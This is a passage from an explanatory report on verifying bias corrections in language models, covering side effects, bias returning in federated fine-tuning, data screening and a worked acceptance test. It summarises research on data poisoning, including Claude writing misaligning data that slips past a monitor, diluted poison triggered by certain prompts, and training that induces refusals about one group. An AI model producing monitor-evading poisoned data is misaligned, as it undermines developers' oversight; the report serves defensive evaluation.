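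Unlike these outside researchers, a developer can compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one. If a gap reverses between the two versions, the added training caused the reversal. To find out whether the anti-bias examples were responsible, the developer can train a second copy of the uncorrected model on the same number of ordinary examples, as Chua and colleagues did in their consistency experiment.

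### Damage to other groups and abilities

Reducing one bias can worsen another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession each time. After each of the 160 corrections, they used StereoSet to measure all four types of bias. Two methods removed a direction from the activations, one was BiasEdit and one was a prompt.

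StereoSet's combined score improved significantly for the targeted type of bias in only 20.6 per cent of cases. It worsened significantly in 31.5 per cent of the tests on the other three types. Corrections aimed at profession bias lowered the profession score by 3.2 points on average.

The combined score can worsen without any increase in bias, because it also counts language ability. If the stereotype score improves from 60 to 55 while the language score drops from 90 to 80, the combined score stays at 72. The religion test had only 78 questions, which gives a single stereotype score a margin of error of about 11 points, so some of the swings there are probably due to chance. Chand and colleagues also removed each direction completely, and gentler edits tend to do less harm. They did not test ordinary fine-tuning, so their percentages are weak evidence about it. But together with the more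 favourable results from the older models, they show that nobody can assume which way the side effects will go.

A check of the corrected model should include a separate count of refusals for each group. In the experiment by Raj and colleagues, training combined with revision made a model look less harmful largely because the model had stopped completing the sentences. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that training can also make a model refuse requests about one chosen topic or group.

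The developer can check general abilities by comparing the original and corrected models on public tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and on whatever else the model does for its users. No set of tests covers every ability, and Anthropic acknowledges that the methods found by its automated researchers may have degraded important capabilities that nobody measured.

### Whether the bias comes back

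Models often get more training after a correction, for example when a company adds new products or a customer fine-tunes its own version. Few researchers have tested whether corrections still work afterward. Anthropic did not check whether its improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The nearest evidence on bias comes from federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own examples and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server. The server averages these changes and returns the new model to everyone, and the process then repeats.

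Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, with three participants and five rounds. Some participants had ordinary instruction data and others had stereotyped answers. The table shows how far the shared model's final CrowS-Pairs score was from the ideal of 50, averaged over three runs with the standard method of combining updates.

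| Model | Before training | No biased participants | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.7 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.0 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.5 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.3 |

When one of the three participants was biased, every model scored 2 to 3 points further from 50 than after clean training. Oddly, all four models also scored further from 50 than when all three participants were biased. But those differences are mostly about 1 point, and a single score based on 1,508 sentence pairs has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The safer conclusion is that a minority of biased data was enough to cancel the small benefit of the clean data.

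These models had never been debiased, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a corrected bias can return, but it does show that the person who made a correction may not control what happens to it. Zhao and colleagues propose giving less weight to participants whose updates score badly for bias. Their server scores the updates with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which are also used to measure the result, so a fair evaluation would need a test the server doesn't use.

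Safety training is similarly fragile. In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a shared model became significantly less safe when 20 per cent of the participants training it were malicious. The malicious participants' LoRA updates looked different from the rest, so a server that sees each update could filter them out. A customer of the finished model can't see the updates and can only repeat the tests after every change, including a move to a new base model when the old one is retired.

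### Checking the training data

Bias corrections often rely on examples that another model generated or another company supplied. Someone should read a sample of them, and software can screen the rest, but neither check guarantees that the data are harmless.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts against the monitor, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often harmless-looking data misalign a model by accident.

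A more basic limit of screening examples one at a time is that it can miss faults that come from combining datasets. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that in small models, a harmful dataset with almost no effect by itself could create a fault once they added clean examples, and that the fault appeared only in response to certain prompts. A developer who approves two datasets separately therefore has to test the model trained on both. This limit also applies to cleaning methods such as the one in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which has a language model judge whether many rows like a given one would make a model misaligned.

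Access to a model's activations can reveal a problem before tests of its answers do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on 6,000 examples, each with a different share of incorrect ones. Misaligned answers began to appear when between 25 and 75 per cent of the examples were incorrect. But a feature inside the model linked to such behaviour became active at 5 per cent, when tests of the answers still found no misalignment. It is unknown whether social bias has similar early signs.

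### An acceptance test

The corrected model goes into use only if it passes an acceptance test. The developer should set the test's limits before training, because a remaining gap of 3 points can easily start to look tolerable after the developer has paid for training.

Suppose a firm wants to remove a bias against four groups of applicants, A to D. It sets aside 4,000 CVs for each group, all different, and makes two versions of each, one that suggests the group and one that suggests the majority. The firm sets these limits:

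- For every group, the whole 95 per cent interval for the gap in interview rates must lie within 2 percentage points of zero.
- The overall interview rate must stay within 3 points of the original model's.
- On 1,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have judged, agreement with the recruiters must not fall by more than 2 points.
- The model must not refuse any of 1,000 ordinary CVs. If it refuses none, the true refusal rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a higher rate would produce at least one refusal 95 per cent of the time.

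If a tenth of the pairs get different decisions, the margin of error is about 1 point for a single group and about 0.5 for the average of all four groups. The results in the table are invented. A negative gap means the group gets fewer interviews.

| Group | Gap before | Gap after | 95% interval after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | Pass |
| B | −3.4 | −0.3 | −1.3 to 0.7 | Pass |
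| C | −2.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Pass |
| D | −2.9 | −3.4 | −4.4 to −2.4 | Fail |
| Average | −3.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 to −0.2 | Within the limit |

The training reduced the average bias by more than three quarters, enough for the model to pass on that measure, but it did not reduce the bias for group D, perhaps because the training examples included too few CVs from that group. The firm should reject this model even if it meets every other limit.

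Requiring every group to pass also makes a good model more likely to fail. A model with no gap for any group would pass all four tests about 84 per cent of the time. Opposite gaps can cancel out within a group too. If the model favours men in group A by 3 points and disfavours women in group A by 3, the group's gap is zero. Testing men and women separately leaves 2,000 CVs for each and widens the margin to 1.4 points, so the firm would need more CVs to keep the same precision.

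After the failure, the firm will probably add examples for group D, train again and repeat the test. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten retrained models each had a true gap of exactly 2 points for one group, and their errors were independent, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that at least one would meet that group's limit. The firm should therefore keep a second set of CVs untouched and use it once, to confirm the model it intends to deploy.
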